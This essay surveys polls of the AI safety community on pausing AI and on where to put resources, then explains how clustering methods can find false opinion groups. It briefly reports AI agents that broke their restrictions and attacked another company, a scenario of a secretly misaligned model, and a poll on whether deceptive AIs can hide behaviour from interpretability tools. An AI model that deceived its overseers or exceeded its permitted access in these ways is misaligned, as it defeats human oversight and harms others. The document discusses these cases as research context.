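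Another worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so the first company to resume training larger models could make a sudden jump instead of a series of small steps. Safety researchers would then have less chance to learn along the way. Supporters of a pause can answer that an agreement could also limit computing power, though this would make the agreement harder to negotiate and enforce.

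If a pause on AI development depends on a major disaster happening first, it might never come. A LessWrong reader raised this problem in response to a proposal for such a pause, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a company learns that its latest model is secretly misaligned because an older model catches it. The reader pointed out that even its writers doubt anyone would catch the model, in which case the public would see no disaster and the race would continue.

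The events of July 2026 offer some evidence for each side. People found out that OpenAI's agents had broken their restrictions, and companies paused some of their work afterwards. But those agents attacked another company and left plenty of traces. A system trying to hide its aims might leave none, so a trigger that worked for failures like July's could miss it.

### The lack of a proven safety method

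The main argument for a pause is that nobody has shown how to make superintelligence safe. If that is right, having the most careful company build it first wouldn't help much, because that company couldn't control it either. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey didn't go that far, but they doubted that their field would finish its work in time.

A pause only helps if researchers can use the extra time. The alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model works internally. Both involve studying existing models, and much of that work remains to be done. But if the dangerous behaviour only appears in more capable systems, researchers will eventually run out of useful things to learn from the current ones. How long a pause should last depends on when that would happen, which surveys haven't covered.

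The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready, and in July 2026 it proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the LessWrong poll, a person with this view could have agreed with "make AI progress very slow" and perhaps with "shut AI down for decades", and disagreed with "never build AGI". The actual votes were close to this pattern.

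Others want the world to be able to pause AI development without committing to a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI if necessary (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The following month more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outran human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*). This position partly answers the objection about enforcement, since governments would set up inspections before deciding whether to pause. It was not among the 21 policies in the forum polls, and its supporters could have ended up almost anywhere on the scale.

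## Where respondents would put more effort

The AI safety community controls much of its own money and working time, and several polls have asked its members which problems should get more of both. In one, taken before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, respondents most wanted more effort to stop people from seizing power with AI. On average, they wanted slightly less effort to stop AI from seizing power for itself.

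### The Summit survey

The survey asked whether the community working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various risks and fields. The 59 respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) gives these averages:

| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| People seizing power with AI | +0.78 |
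| "Better futures", or improving the long-run future beyond making sure that humanity has one | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

On the first of these, 43 of the 59 (73%) said "more" or "much more". One respondent expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and preferred to spend the community's resources on the risk of authoritarian takeover, which those agencies might themselves cause.

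How strongly people felt is harder to judge. An average of 0.78 from 59 people is a total of 46 points, only three more than if all 43 supporters had said "more", worth one point each, and everyone else had been neutral. Either very few people said "much more", or the people who wanted less cancelled most of the extra points from those answers.

The organisers thought the result for misaligned AI was perhaps the most surprising for this audience. But the total was only eight points below zero. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the 95% confidence interval for a random sample would run from about −0.4 to +0.1, so the true average could easily be neutral. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

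Respondents could also choose, from 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%, or about nine votes. This is not a strong rejection, because the average sub-field would have received only 21% (3/14), or about 12 votes, even if everyone had used all three choices.

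One respondent chose sub-fields that would prepare society for a serious but survivable AI crisis. They thought the response would depend heavily on preparation done beforehand. Another thought that most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, and wanted the field to recruit more experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the survey, and the organisers say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. There may be a trivial error in the results for the question about sub-fields. Only 58 people answered it, but nine votes out of 58 would round to 16%, whereas nine out of 59 would round to 15%.

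The report's list of areas of "broad consensus" calls for more caution than its averages do. It includes the claims that the field is short of talented people rather than money, and that risks from AI that obeys its owners could be as important as misalignment. These claims come from memos that attendees wrote for the Summit, not from survey questions. Whoever summarises memos has to decide how many of them amount to a consensus, and a reader can't check that decision by recalculating an average.

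### Short and long timelines

The average for misaligned AI combines two groups with different views. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median forecast was 2033, so at most 29 of the 59 respondents expected AGI by 2032.

The split has at least two plausible explanations. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 may think other problems can wait, because only a few years remain to make AGI safe. Someone who expects it in 2036 may think that technical work will keep growing anyway and that other dangers are more neglected.

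The split also depends on what counts as AGI. The organisers defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and many of those jobs are physical. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. A person who expects AI to master office work in 2031 but robots to catch up in 2034 is in the long-timeline group, although they may feel as much urgency as people in the short-timeline group. Because the boundary was so close to the median, a narrower definition could have moved many people across it.

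Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk. The organisers report a correlation of −0.25 between the year a respondent expected AGI and the probability they gave for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A correlation of −1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship, with later dates going with lower risk, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

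With 59 people, a correlation this weak could be due to chance. The usual check is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation *r* into a number *z* with a roughly normal distribution:

- *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) = −0.255
- standard error = 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√56 = 0.134
- 95% interval for *z* = −0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134, or −0.517 to 0.007

Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01. It just includes zero, so the survey is weak evidence that the relationship exists. Even if the correlation is exactly −0.25, timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25²).

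Those estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Some of the variation came from how respondents interpreted "disempowerment". One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Because respondents interpreted the question differently, any real relationship between their answers looks weaker than it is.

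### Why "more resources" doesn't mean "more important"

One Summit respondent thought all the listed issues were extremely important and deserved much more support, so they answered mainly based on which seemed most neglected.

An extra dollar usually does less good in an area that already has plenty of money. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on a problem produces a benefit of *a* × ln(*x*), where *a* measures the problem's importance. The next million then adds about *a*/*x*. As an invented example, suppose misaligned AI has an importance of 10 and a budget of $100 million, while human takeover has an importance of 4 and a budget of $10 million. The next million adds about 0.1 if spent on misaligned AI and 0.4 if spent on human takeover. Human takeover should therefore get the extra money until its budget reaches $40 million, when another million would add the same benefit in either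 area.

An area may also be important but hard to make progress on. CaML's June 2026 polls included the statement that research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on. Tristan Katz of Rethink Priorities, a think tank, commented under Brazilek and colleagues' post that some people should do this work. But he knew of no reliable test for consciousness in AI, and since some people were already working on the problem, he thought more work would probably achieve little.

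So the Summit's −0.14 doesn't show that respondents had stopped worrying about misaligned AI. A funder can use the answer to decide on the next grant if budgets haven't changed much since February 2026, but a journalist who wants to know what the field fears most would need to ask a different question.

### The missing option to slow AI down

One respondent wanted a separate category for an AI slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have rated it "much more". They agreed it would be "a heavy lift", but thought that all the plans for continuing at full speed looked fragile.

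A slowdown didn't fit the question well, because most of the categories were dangers or causes, such as human takeover and digital sentience, and a slowdown is a way to reduce several dangers at once. It would have fit better among the sub-fields, where a supporter could choose advocacy, policy and governance, or US-China relations, which were all among the most popular choices. But someone who wants mandatory audits and no pause could choose the same three, so we can't tell how much of the support for advocacy was support for slowing AI.

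### Fifty-three specific goals

A longer list of options avoids part of this problem. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the project. Of the 229 people contacted, 107 (47%) responded (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*).

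Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". These are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. In global health, an equivalent might be developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), an interview with one of the survey's organisers, gives two examples at about this level: better monitoring of large computing clusters around the world, and more government spending on security features in AI chips. Two people who both choose "policy and governance" could disagree about either goal.

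The survey also included a question about each respondent's "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. These plans help to explain the ratings, since someone whose plan depends on international inspections has a reason to fund the monitoring of computing clusters, while someone who relies on companies to be careful may not.

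Rethink Priorities left the ratings out of its public post and put them in an online folder, at first only for people who requested access. It expected readers to follow a policy on sharing the information. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but the policy stayed in force. This secrecy may protect sensitive strategy, but it makes a survey less useful for correcting the community's mistaken beliefs about itself.

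The ratings are also old. Rethink Priorities did the survey before ChatGPT's release, and one of its organisers later warned that readers might notice odd omissions because events had since opened new opportunities for policy. Aird recalled in the interview that respondents put a 50% chance on transformative AI by roughly 2042. Just over three years later, the Summit's median for AGI was 2033. The definitions and respondents differed, so the gap doesn't measure how far opinion moved, but people who thought they had 20 years may have favoured slower-acting goals.

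### Experts in 2023 and 2024

Before the Meta Coordination Forum of 2023, another event for leaders in effective altruism, its organisers sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, received 19 responses. They advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts well known to the centre's experienced employees. The same centre ran the 2026 Summit, so the two surveys probably share some bias.

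The experts most wanted the field to recruit information security specialists, followed by machine-learning academics and promising doctoral students. Eleven experts worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, with three in both groups. Information security specialists ranked first in both groups, though they tied with doctoral students in the technical one. Current policymakers ranked second in the governance group and tied for third in the technical group. The two groups' preferences differed less than one might expect, and Justen and colleagues warned that any differences between such small groups might not be meaningful.

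The experts disagreed more about timing. Roughly eight wanted the field to pace itself because they expected its influence to remain high for five to ten years. About five thought the next few months were especially valuable for policy, and four or five thought the same of the next one or two years for the field in general. Those who wanted to hurry mentioned short timelines, the coming British AI summit and the American election, while the others expected more opportunities and thought the field was immature. More opportunities did come, as the bills and the calls for a slower pace in 2026 show, but the field might still have achieved more by hurrying in 2023.

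Respondents also disagreed about what share of effective altruism's resources should go to AI safety over the next one or two years. The survey told them to assume the share was 30%, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One expert suggested 25% because the current marginal uses of resources weren't very exciting, but wondered whether better uses might justify more than 30%.

The survey also invited suggestions, which included audits, limits on computing power, a pause or ban on AGI, and a ban on open-source language models. Respondents didn't rate each other's suggestions, so we don't know how many of the 19 would have supported each one.

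The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR AI, took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside.

Two of these are technical, whereas the leading choices at the 2026 Summit were advocacy and governance. But the interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, while Summit respondents said what needed significantly more resources. Someone could have answered "interpretability" in 2023 and "advocacy" in 2026 without changing their mind about either, so the difference doesn't show that the field turned from research to politics.

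The interviewees thought the community had made mistakes in politics, but they disagreed about which. Some criticised it for ignoring policy in the past, and others for advocating a pause they considered unhelpful. Many criticised MIRI, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview. The count for each view is a minimum, since not every subject came up in every conversation. For example, seven people accepted the standard story of takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, two explicitly rejected it, and the other eight's positions are unknown.

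### The alignment controversies polls

In 2026, CaML polled a wider group on contested statements. One of the seven in the June round was that aligning AI to specific values is underrated in research compared with "control", meaning methods for keeping AI in check even if its values are wrong. One commenter called control a waste of time. Another, Dawn Drescher, preferred control to an incomplete alignment method that might backfire, and saw it as a stopgap that could gain a few years.

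For the July round, CaML first polled a panel of 14 named researchers (one version of the announcement gave 15), then opened the polls to EA Forum users. It later published the promised comparison. CaML received 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement, and converted the answers to a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The panel and the forum voters differed most over s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. On the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on existential risks, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters −1.2.

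Several panellists specialise in suffering or in the welfare of animals and digital minds, so the direction of the gap is unsurprising. The panel's answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2, which for 14 people gives a standard error of 3.2/√14, or about 0.86. Using the *t* distribution for small samples, the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to +3.0. Even if CaML had drawn the panel at random from a larger group of similar researchers, we couldn't be confident that the group leaned towards s-risks.

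The two groups agreed that s-risk research was not making good progress. Only three of 73 forum voters thought it was on track, and none of the three felt strongly. A funder might take slow progress as a sign that the area is neglected and needs more money, or that nobody knows what to do with more money. One respondent saw few promising research directions, which supports the second interpretation.

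Another drawback of the scale is that it doesn't measure how much more effort people want. CaML told voters in July to use their percentage of agreement to state how confident they were that a statement was true. Someone certain that s-risk work deserves slightly more of the next dollar should therefore agree completely, while someone who thinks it may deserve far more, but isn't sure, should agree less. The Summit's scale did record how much more effort people wanted, which is closer to what a funder needs.

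Forum voters were especially divided (a standard deviation of 3.1) over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspects they judged neglect by different standards. People who agreed tended to compare the attention animals and digital minds receive with the amount of suffering at stake, while people who disagreed compared it with what most of society thinks. A question about how to spend the next $1 million would avoid this ambiguity, because voters would only have to compare possible uses of the money.

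The most popular statement was that alignment should promote compassion in AI, alongside traits such as honesty. On the forum, 89% agreed, but CaML didn't ask the panel about it. The result suits CaML's mission, and respondents could agree without giving anything up. One voter objected that compassion is poorly defined and could make an AI more or less paternalistic, depending on how it is interpreted.

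FAR AI's interviewees favoured technical research, but 84% of the forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel was close to neutral, at +0.4. One panellist thought AIs would hide behaviour this way only if developers put strong pressure on a model during training or gave it great influence over the training of its successors. If so, interpretability is still worth funding, but the money will achieve more at companies that avoid those practices.

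## How respondents are sorted into groups by their answers

The Summit's organisers chose the dividing line themselves when they compared people who expected AGI by 2032 with people who expected it later. In cluster analysis, the groups come from the answers. A researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and a computer sorts people with similar rows into groups, called clusters. It will produce clusters from any table, even one in which opinions vary evenly from one extreme to the other, so most of the difficulty is in finding out whether the clusters reflect real divisions in opinion.

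### Scaling and missing answers

If respondents answer one question with a year between 2027 and 2100 and another by rating their agreement from −2 to 2, differences in the year will outweigh all others when the respondents are grouped. The usual remedy is to standardise the answers to each question by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Schuett and colleagues did this before looking for groups in their survey data.

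Standardising exaggerates small differences when nearly everybody agrees. Suppose 50 of 51 people strongly agree with a statement and one person only somewhat agrees. After standardising, that person is 7.2 units away from everyone else, while people on opposite sides of an evenly split yes-or-no question are only about 2 units apart. Most methods square these gaps, so the one "somewhat agree" would count 13 times as much as a disagreement on the most divisive question. A researcher can avoid this by dropping near-unanimous statements, or by not standardising answers that already share a scale.

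People also skip questions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which groups members of citizens' assemblies by their ratings, replaces each missing answer with the average answer to that question. Someone who skipped most of the questions then looks like a moderate, and two people who skipped the same question count as agreeing on it perfectly. A few missing answers do little harm, but about a quarter of the answers to GovAI's optional statements were missing. The alternative is to compare each pair of people only on questions they both answered, though some pairs may have few such questions.

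### The distance between two respondents

The most common measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

*d* = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … )

Here *x*₁ is one person's answer to the first statement and *y*₁ is the other person's. If Ana's answers to three statements are 2, 2 and −1, and Ben's are 1, 2 and 2, the distance between them is √(1 + 0 + 9), or about 3.2. The third statement accounts for nearly all of this distance because the differences are squared, so a three-point disagreement counts as much as nine one-point disagreements.

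Euclidean distance can also confuse people's answering style with their opinions. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" 50 times is √50, or about 7.1, away from someone who ticks "somewhat agree" 50 times, though they support the same policies. Another option is to measure the angle between two sets of answers. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) explain in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* that this is more sensitive to the pattern of someone's answers than to their overall level. But it also treats mild and passionate supporters of a pause alike, which a pollster may not want.

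### Drawing many answers in two dimensions

Nobody can draw a graph with 50 axes, one for each statement. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a flat map that keeps as much of the variation between people as two axes can. It gives each statement a weight, *w*, and each person a score:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

The *z*s are the person's standardised answers to the *m* statements. For the first component, PCA sets the weights so that people's scores vary as much as possible, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, along a direction at right angles to the first.

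The researcher then interprets each axis by looking at which statements have large weights on it. Other information about the respondents helps to check that interpretation. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) maps candidates in Swiss parliamentary elections by their answers to 75 policy questions. The axes can be read as left–right and conservative–liberal, and colouring the candidates by party shows whether that reading makes sense. The AI safety community has no parties, so the axis labels on a map of its members are harder to check.

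A two-dimensional map also leaves out much of the variation in people's votes. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper on the opinion-mapping tool of that name, describes a Taiwanese consultation about Uber in which the first component captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%. The map left out the other 72% or so, so two people could be close together on it and still disagree about a great deal.

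The first principal component can account for much of the variation in answers even when respondents don't form groups. If every pair of *m* statements has the same positive correlation, *r*, the component accounts for (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m* of the variation. For eight statements with a modest correlation of 0.3, that is 39%, whether respondents form two blocs or a single continuous spread.

### How k-means works

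K-means is the standard way to divide people into a chosen number of groups, *k*:

1. Choose *k* starting centres, for example *k* respondents picked at random.
2. Put each person in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its group's members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

Suppose six people rate their support for a pause as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and we ask for two groups. If the starting centres are at 1 and 6, the people at 1, 2 and 3 join one group and the people at 4, 5 and 6 join the other. The centres move to 2 and 5, nobody changes group, and the procedure stops. The sum of squared distances between people and their centres, known as inertia, is 4.

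If the starting centres are at 1 and 2 instead, the groups become {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, with centres at 1.5 and 4.5. The person at 3 is equally far from both centres. A program that keeps tied people in their current group will stop there, with an inertia of 5.5. K-means doesn't check whether a different start would have worked better, so researchers run it many times and keep the result with the lowest inertia. *The Deliberative Deficit* used 30 random starts.

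### Choosing the number of groups

Inertia always falls as *k* rises, and it reaches zero when everyone has a group to themselves. The elbow method plots inertia against *k* and looks for a bend after which extra groups reduce it much less. For the six people above, inertia falls from 17.5 with one group to 4 with two and 1.5 with three, so the bend is at two. But there is no gap between the two groups. People spread evenly along a line will always produce a curve like this, because *k* groups leave roughly 1/*k*² of the original inertia.

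The silhouette score compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group. For each person, *a* is the mean distance to the other members of their own group, *b* is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group, and

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

*Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987) introduced the silhouette score because clustering methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". A score near 1 means a person clearly belongs in their group, 0 means they are on the border between groups, and a negative score suggests they are in the wrong group. Someone alone in a group gets 0 by convention. Researchers average the scores and usually choose the number of groups, *k*, that gives the highest average. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) gives a common rule of thumb that an average above 0.5 is evidence of groups and one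 above 0.7 is strong evidence.

The table below compares our six people with evenly spaced answers to six others, who answered 1, 1.5, 2, 5, 5.5 and 6. It lists only the lower half of each set, because the upper half is its mirror image.

| Answers | Person | *a* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Evenly spaced | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Evenly spaced | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
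| With a gap | 1 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| With a gap | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 |
| With a gap | 2 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.79 |

The average silhouette score is 0.83 for the people with a gap between them and 0.51 for the evenly spaced people. The evenly spaced people therefore pass the rule of thumb, even though the person at 3 is closer to the person at 4, in the other group, than to the person at 1, in their own. Splitting the evenly spaced people into three groups would score only 0.42, so the silhouette method would report two groups.

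Polling more people doesn't help. If thousands of respondents were spread evenly along the scale and we split them in the middle, the average would rise to about 0.63. An ordinary significance test doesn't help either. A *t*-test comparing the two halves of our six evenly spaced answers gives *p* ≈ 0.02, but only because k-means had already separated the low answers from the high ones. Pinto and colleagues warn against this circular use of tests, which is common in psychology.

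Ungrouped data usually score lower when a survey has more questions. Pinto and colleagues simulated 2,000 people with six measurements each. When the measurements were unrelated and followed a bell curve, the best score was about 0.12. When the measurements were correlated but people still formed a single cloud, k-means split the cloud in half and scored about 0.26. Five well-separated groups scored 0.82. In another simulation, with five overlapping groups, the best score was 0.52, and it came from dividing people into two groups instead of five. A fixed threshold of 0.5 can therefore be too easy to meet in a survey with one question and too hard in a survey with many.

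A single respondent with unusual answers can also produce a high score. Rousseeuw gives the example of seven identical objects and one distant outlier, which score 0.88 as two groups. Unequal group sizes cause a different problem. In the network simulations in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), the silhouette often merged small groups when one group was much larger than the rest. If the same happens with survey answers, a poll with one large faction and two small ones could easily appear to contain only two groups.

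### Correlated statements are not groups of people

*SimPol* (2026), a study of political beliefs in Europe, describes two ways to analyze a table of answers. Researchers can measure distances between the rows to see which respondents are alike, or correlations between the columns to see which beliefs go together. It is easy to find a correlation between beliefs and mistakenly report it as a group of respondents.

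Suppose people differ in their general caution about AI, *t*, as smoothly as they differ in height. Each person's answer to each question is √0.6 × *t* + √0.4 × *e*, where *e* is random variation specific to that person and question, and both *t* and *e* have a standard deviation of 1. Any two answers then have a correlation of 0.6. People who want a pause will usually want audits and licences too, even though there is no gap anywhere between the most and least cautious people. A researcher who saw only the correlation could mistakenly describe a "pause camp".

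Respondents can also form groups when their answers are uncorrelated. Suppose a quarter of respondents want both a pause and open-source models, a quarter want only a pause, a quarter want only open-source models, and a quarter want neither. The correlation between the two answers is zero, but there are four distinct groups.

More elaborate methods also find false groups when answers are correlated. *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* simulated 200 people from a single population, with eight measurements that had correlations of 0.3, and used a statistical model to choose the number of groups. The model found between two and four groups in all 1,000 runs. These groups generally differed only in their overall level, such as low, middle and high. If a poll on AI policy produces groups that support everything strongly, moderately or weakly, the first explanation to consider is that the respondents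 are a single population with correlated answers.

### Polis: participants write the statements

Polis is a free online tool that applies PCA and k-means to participants' votes on a list of statements. An organiser writes the first statements, and participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one at a time. Unusually, participants can also add statements for others to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The organiser had written a median of 23 statements before voting began, and in the median conversation these made up about 18% of the final list.

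Letting participants add their own statements is useful when a pollster doesn't yet know which distinctions matter. In CIP's *Mapping the AI Hyperspace*, a Polis conversation prompted by the 2023 pause letter, the organisers advised participants to rewrite any statement they almost agreed with until they did agree. Someone who wants a pause only if it is global can add that as a statement. The organisers also warned that the result could not be fully representative, since anyone could take part.

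Organisers keep a good deal of control because they can reject statements. The software also gives priority to statements that are new, that separate people on the map, or that many people support. According to Gelauff, if two statements have ten votes each and separate people equally well, one that everybody agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everybody disagreed with. An unpopular policy can therefore disappear from view after a few votes. A bug removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026.

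Small and colleagues describe how Polis forms its groups:

1. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. It removes people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It uses PCA to place everyone else on a flat map.
4. It moves people outwards by a factor of √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number a person voted on. Otherwise, people with few votes would bunch up in the middle.
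5. It runs k-means on the map for two to five groups and chooses the number with the best silhouette score.

The outward push assumes that people would keep voting as they began. Small and colleagues call the push "somewhat ad hoc" and note that Polis violates the assumption by showing the most revealing statements first. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data and that some people end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

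Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) shows how sparse the data from a small event can be. The 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements, only 45% of the possible total. Polis left 15 people ungrouped and divided the others into groups of 17, 21 and 8. In the group of eight, support for two statements was 83% and 86%, which probably means five of six voters and six of seven.

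Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (1 + agreements)/(2 + votes), then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score. Suppose one group has 40 voters and another has 10. If 38 people in the large group and 2 in the small group agree with a statement, its overall support is 80% but its score is 39/42 × 3/12 = 0.23. If 28 and 7 agree with another statement, its support is 70% but its score is 29/42 × 8/12 = 0.46. The second statement ranks higher because each group's estimate has equal weight, whatever the group's size. In the Taiwanese consultation, supporters and opponents of Uber both wanted compulsory liability insurance, which a count of the two sides would not have shown.

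A weakness of this score is that it depends on the groups, and Polis always reports at least two. Gelauff found that it had reported exactly two in 85 of 114 conversations, but it would often do so even if opinion varied continuously, without distinct groups. The order in which votes arrive can also affect the result, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, his number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate, but an organiser shouldn't base an argument on there being exactly three groups.

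Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. A forum poll with 39 voters is near that minimum. A group this size could still reasonably use Polis to discover new proposals, but not to count its factions.

### Latent class analysis

K-means assigns each respondent to exactly one group. Latent class analysis, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed around 1950, instead gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each group, or class. It assumes that members of a class all have the same chance of agreeing with a given statement and that, within a class, a person's answers to different statements are independent of one another.

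Suppose there are two equally large classes. In one, 90% of people support a pause and 90% support audits. In the other, 20% support a pause and 80% support audits. For someone who supports both policies, the probability of belonging to the first class is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.405/0.485 ≈ 84%

Researchers don't know the size of each class or how likely its members are to agree, so they use a computer to search for the values that make the observed answers most likely. The method suits yes-or-no answers better than k-means does, and it shows which people are hard to place. It also allows for the possibility that all respondents belong to one class. Researchers usually compare different numbers of classes with a measure such as the Bayesian information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well but penalises complexity.

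Small samples are a serious problem, because a model with *c* classes and *m* yes-or-no statements estimates *cm* + *c* − 1 numbers. Three classes and ten statements require 32 numbers, almost one for each of the 39 voters in the 2025 forum poll. Fitting the model may then produce a class built around two or three unusual people. This can happen in large samples too. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) applies a related method to 1,566 respondents in an American opinion poll and reports eight classes, one with five members.

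The model assumes that answers are independent within each class, which can produce false groups at any sample size. If caution varies smoothly across respondents, answers within a broad class will still be correlated, and the model can fit that correlation only by adding classes. The false groups in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* came from a similar model.

Even real divisions may not match the sides people recognise. A related method in *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) sorts 434 members of the US House of Representatives into five main clusters by their votes on 16 issues, although the members belong to only two parties. The extra clusters may be real factions, but a reader who didn't know about the parties might conclude that the House had five sides.

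### Q methodology

The psychologist William Stephenson introduced Q methodology in 1935 to study viewpoints in small groups. Participants sort statements into a fixed number of slots, from "most disagree" to "most agree", instead of rating each statement separately. For example, the slots for nine policy statements might be −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Somebody who supports all nine policies still has to put three of them below zero. This forced ranking would be valuable in the AI safety community, whose members tend to agree with nearly every precaution a pollster lists.

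The researcher then calculates correlations between people instead of between statements. Because everyone uses the same slots, the correlation between two people is

*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² / (2Σ*x*²)

where *d* is the difference between the slots in which they put a given statement, and the *x*s are the values of the slots. In our example, Σ*x*² is 12. If two people's squared differences add up to 6, their correlation is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. Factor analysis, a relative of PCA, then reduces these correlations to a few typical ways of sorting the statements. Each person's "loading" shows how closely they match each one.

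Q methodology can work with 20 or 30 well-chosen people, because the reliability of a loading depends mostly on the number of statements. A common threshold for a significant loading is 2.58/√*N* for *N* statements, or 0.43 for 36 statements. But a Q study can't show how common a viewpoint is. If 12 of 20 participants share one, this mostly reflects whom the researcher invited. In a very small study, a viewpoint may also be based on just two people who happen to think alike. One person can match two viewpoints fairly well or none at all, so a viewpoint isn't the same as a group of people.

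### Checking the groups

Researchers can test a set of groups in several ways:

- **Resampling.** Leave out some respondents at random, group the rest again, and repeat this many times. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, where 1 means that they are identical and 0 means that they agree no better than chance.
- **Removing statements.** Leave out each statement in turn. This matters especially in Polis, where participants often submit near-duplicates. Five versions of "pause AI now" count about five times as much in the squared distances as one version does.
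- **Simulated data without groups.** Run the same analysis on artificial respondents who form a single cloud, and see how often they score as well as the real ones.
- **Fresh respondents.** Group a new sample separately. Then sort the same people by the old sample's centres, and see how well the two groupings agree.

Only the check against simulated data tests whether there is a gap between the groups. When Pinto and colleagues split their single correlated cloud of points in two, repeated runs from different starting points produced matching groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00. The split would probably also hold up if they resampled the data, dropped a statement or drew a new sample, because a long cloud tends to split across the middle each time. The other checks can still reveal groups that depend on a few people or on one question, which is a real danger with 50 respondents.

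*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* applied this test to a division of patients into three groups, which had a silhouette score of 0.34. The researchers repeated the analysis on simulated datasets drawn from a single normal distribution, and 19% of them scored at least as high (*p* = 0.19). The score of 0.34 was therefore no evidence for subtypes of depression, though this doesn't prove that there are none.

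The simulated respondents need the same correlations between answers as the real ones, or the test is far too easy to pass. In the simulations by Pinto and colleagues, a correlated cloud scored 0.26 and an uncorrelated one about 0.12, so a researcher who compared the two would wrongly find two groups in the correlated cloud. The simulated data should also have the same number of people, the same answer scale and the same missing answers, and the computer should choose *k* afresh each time.

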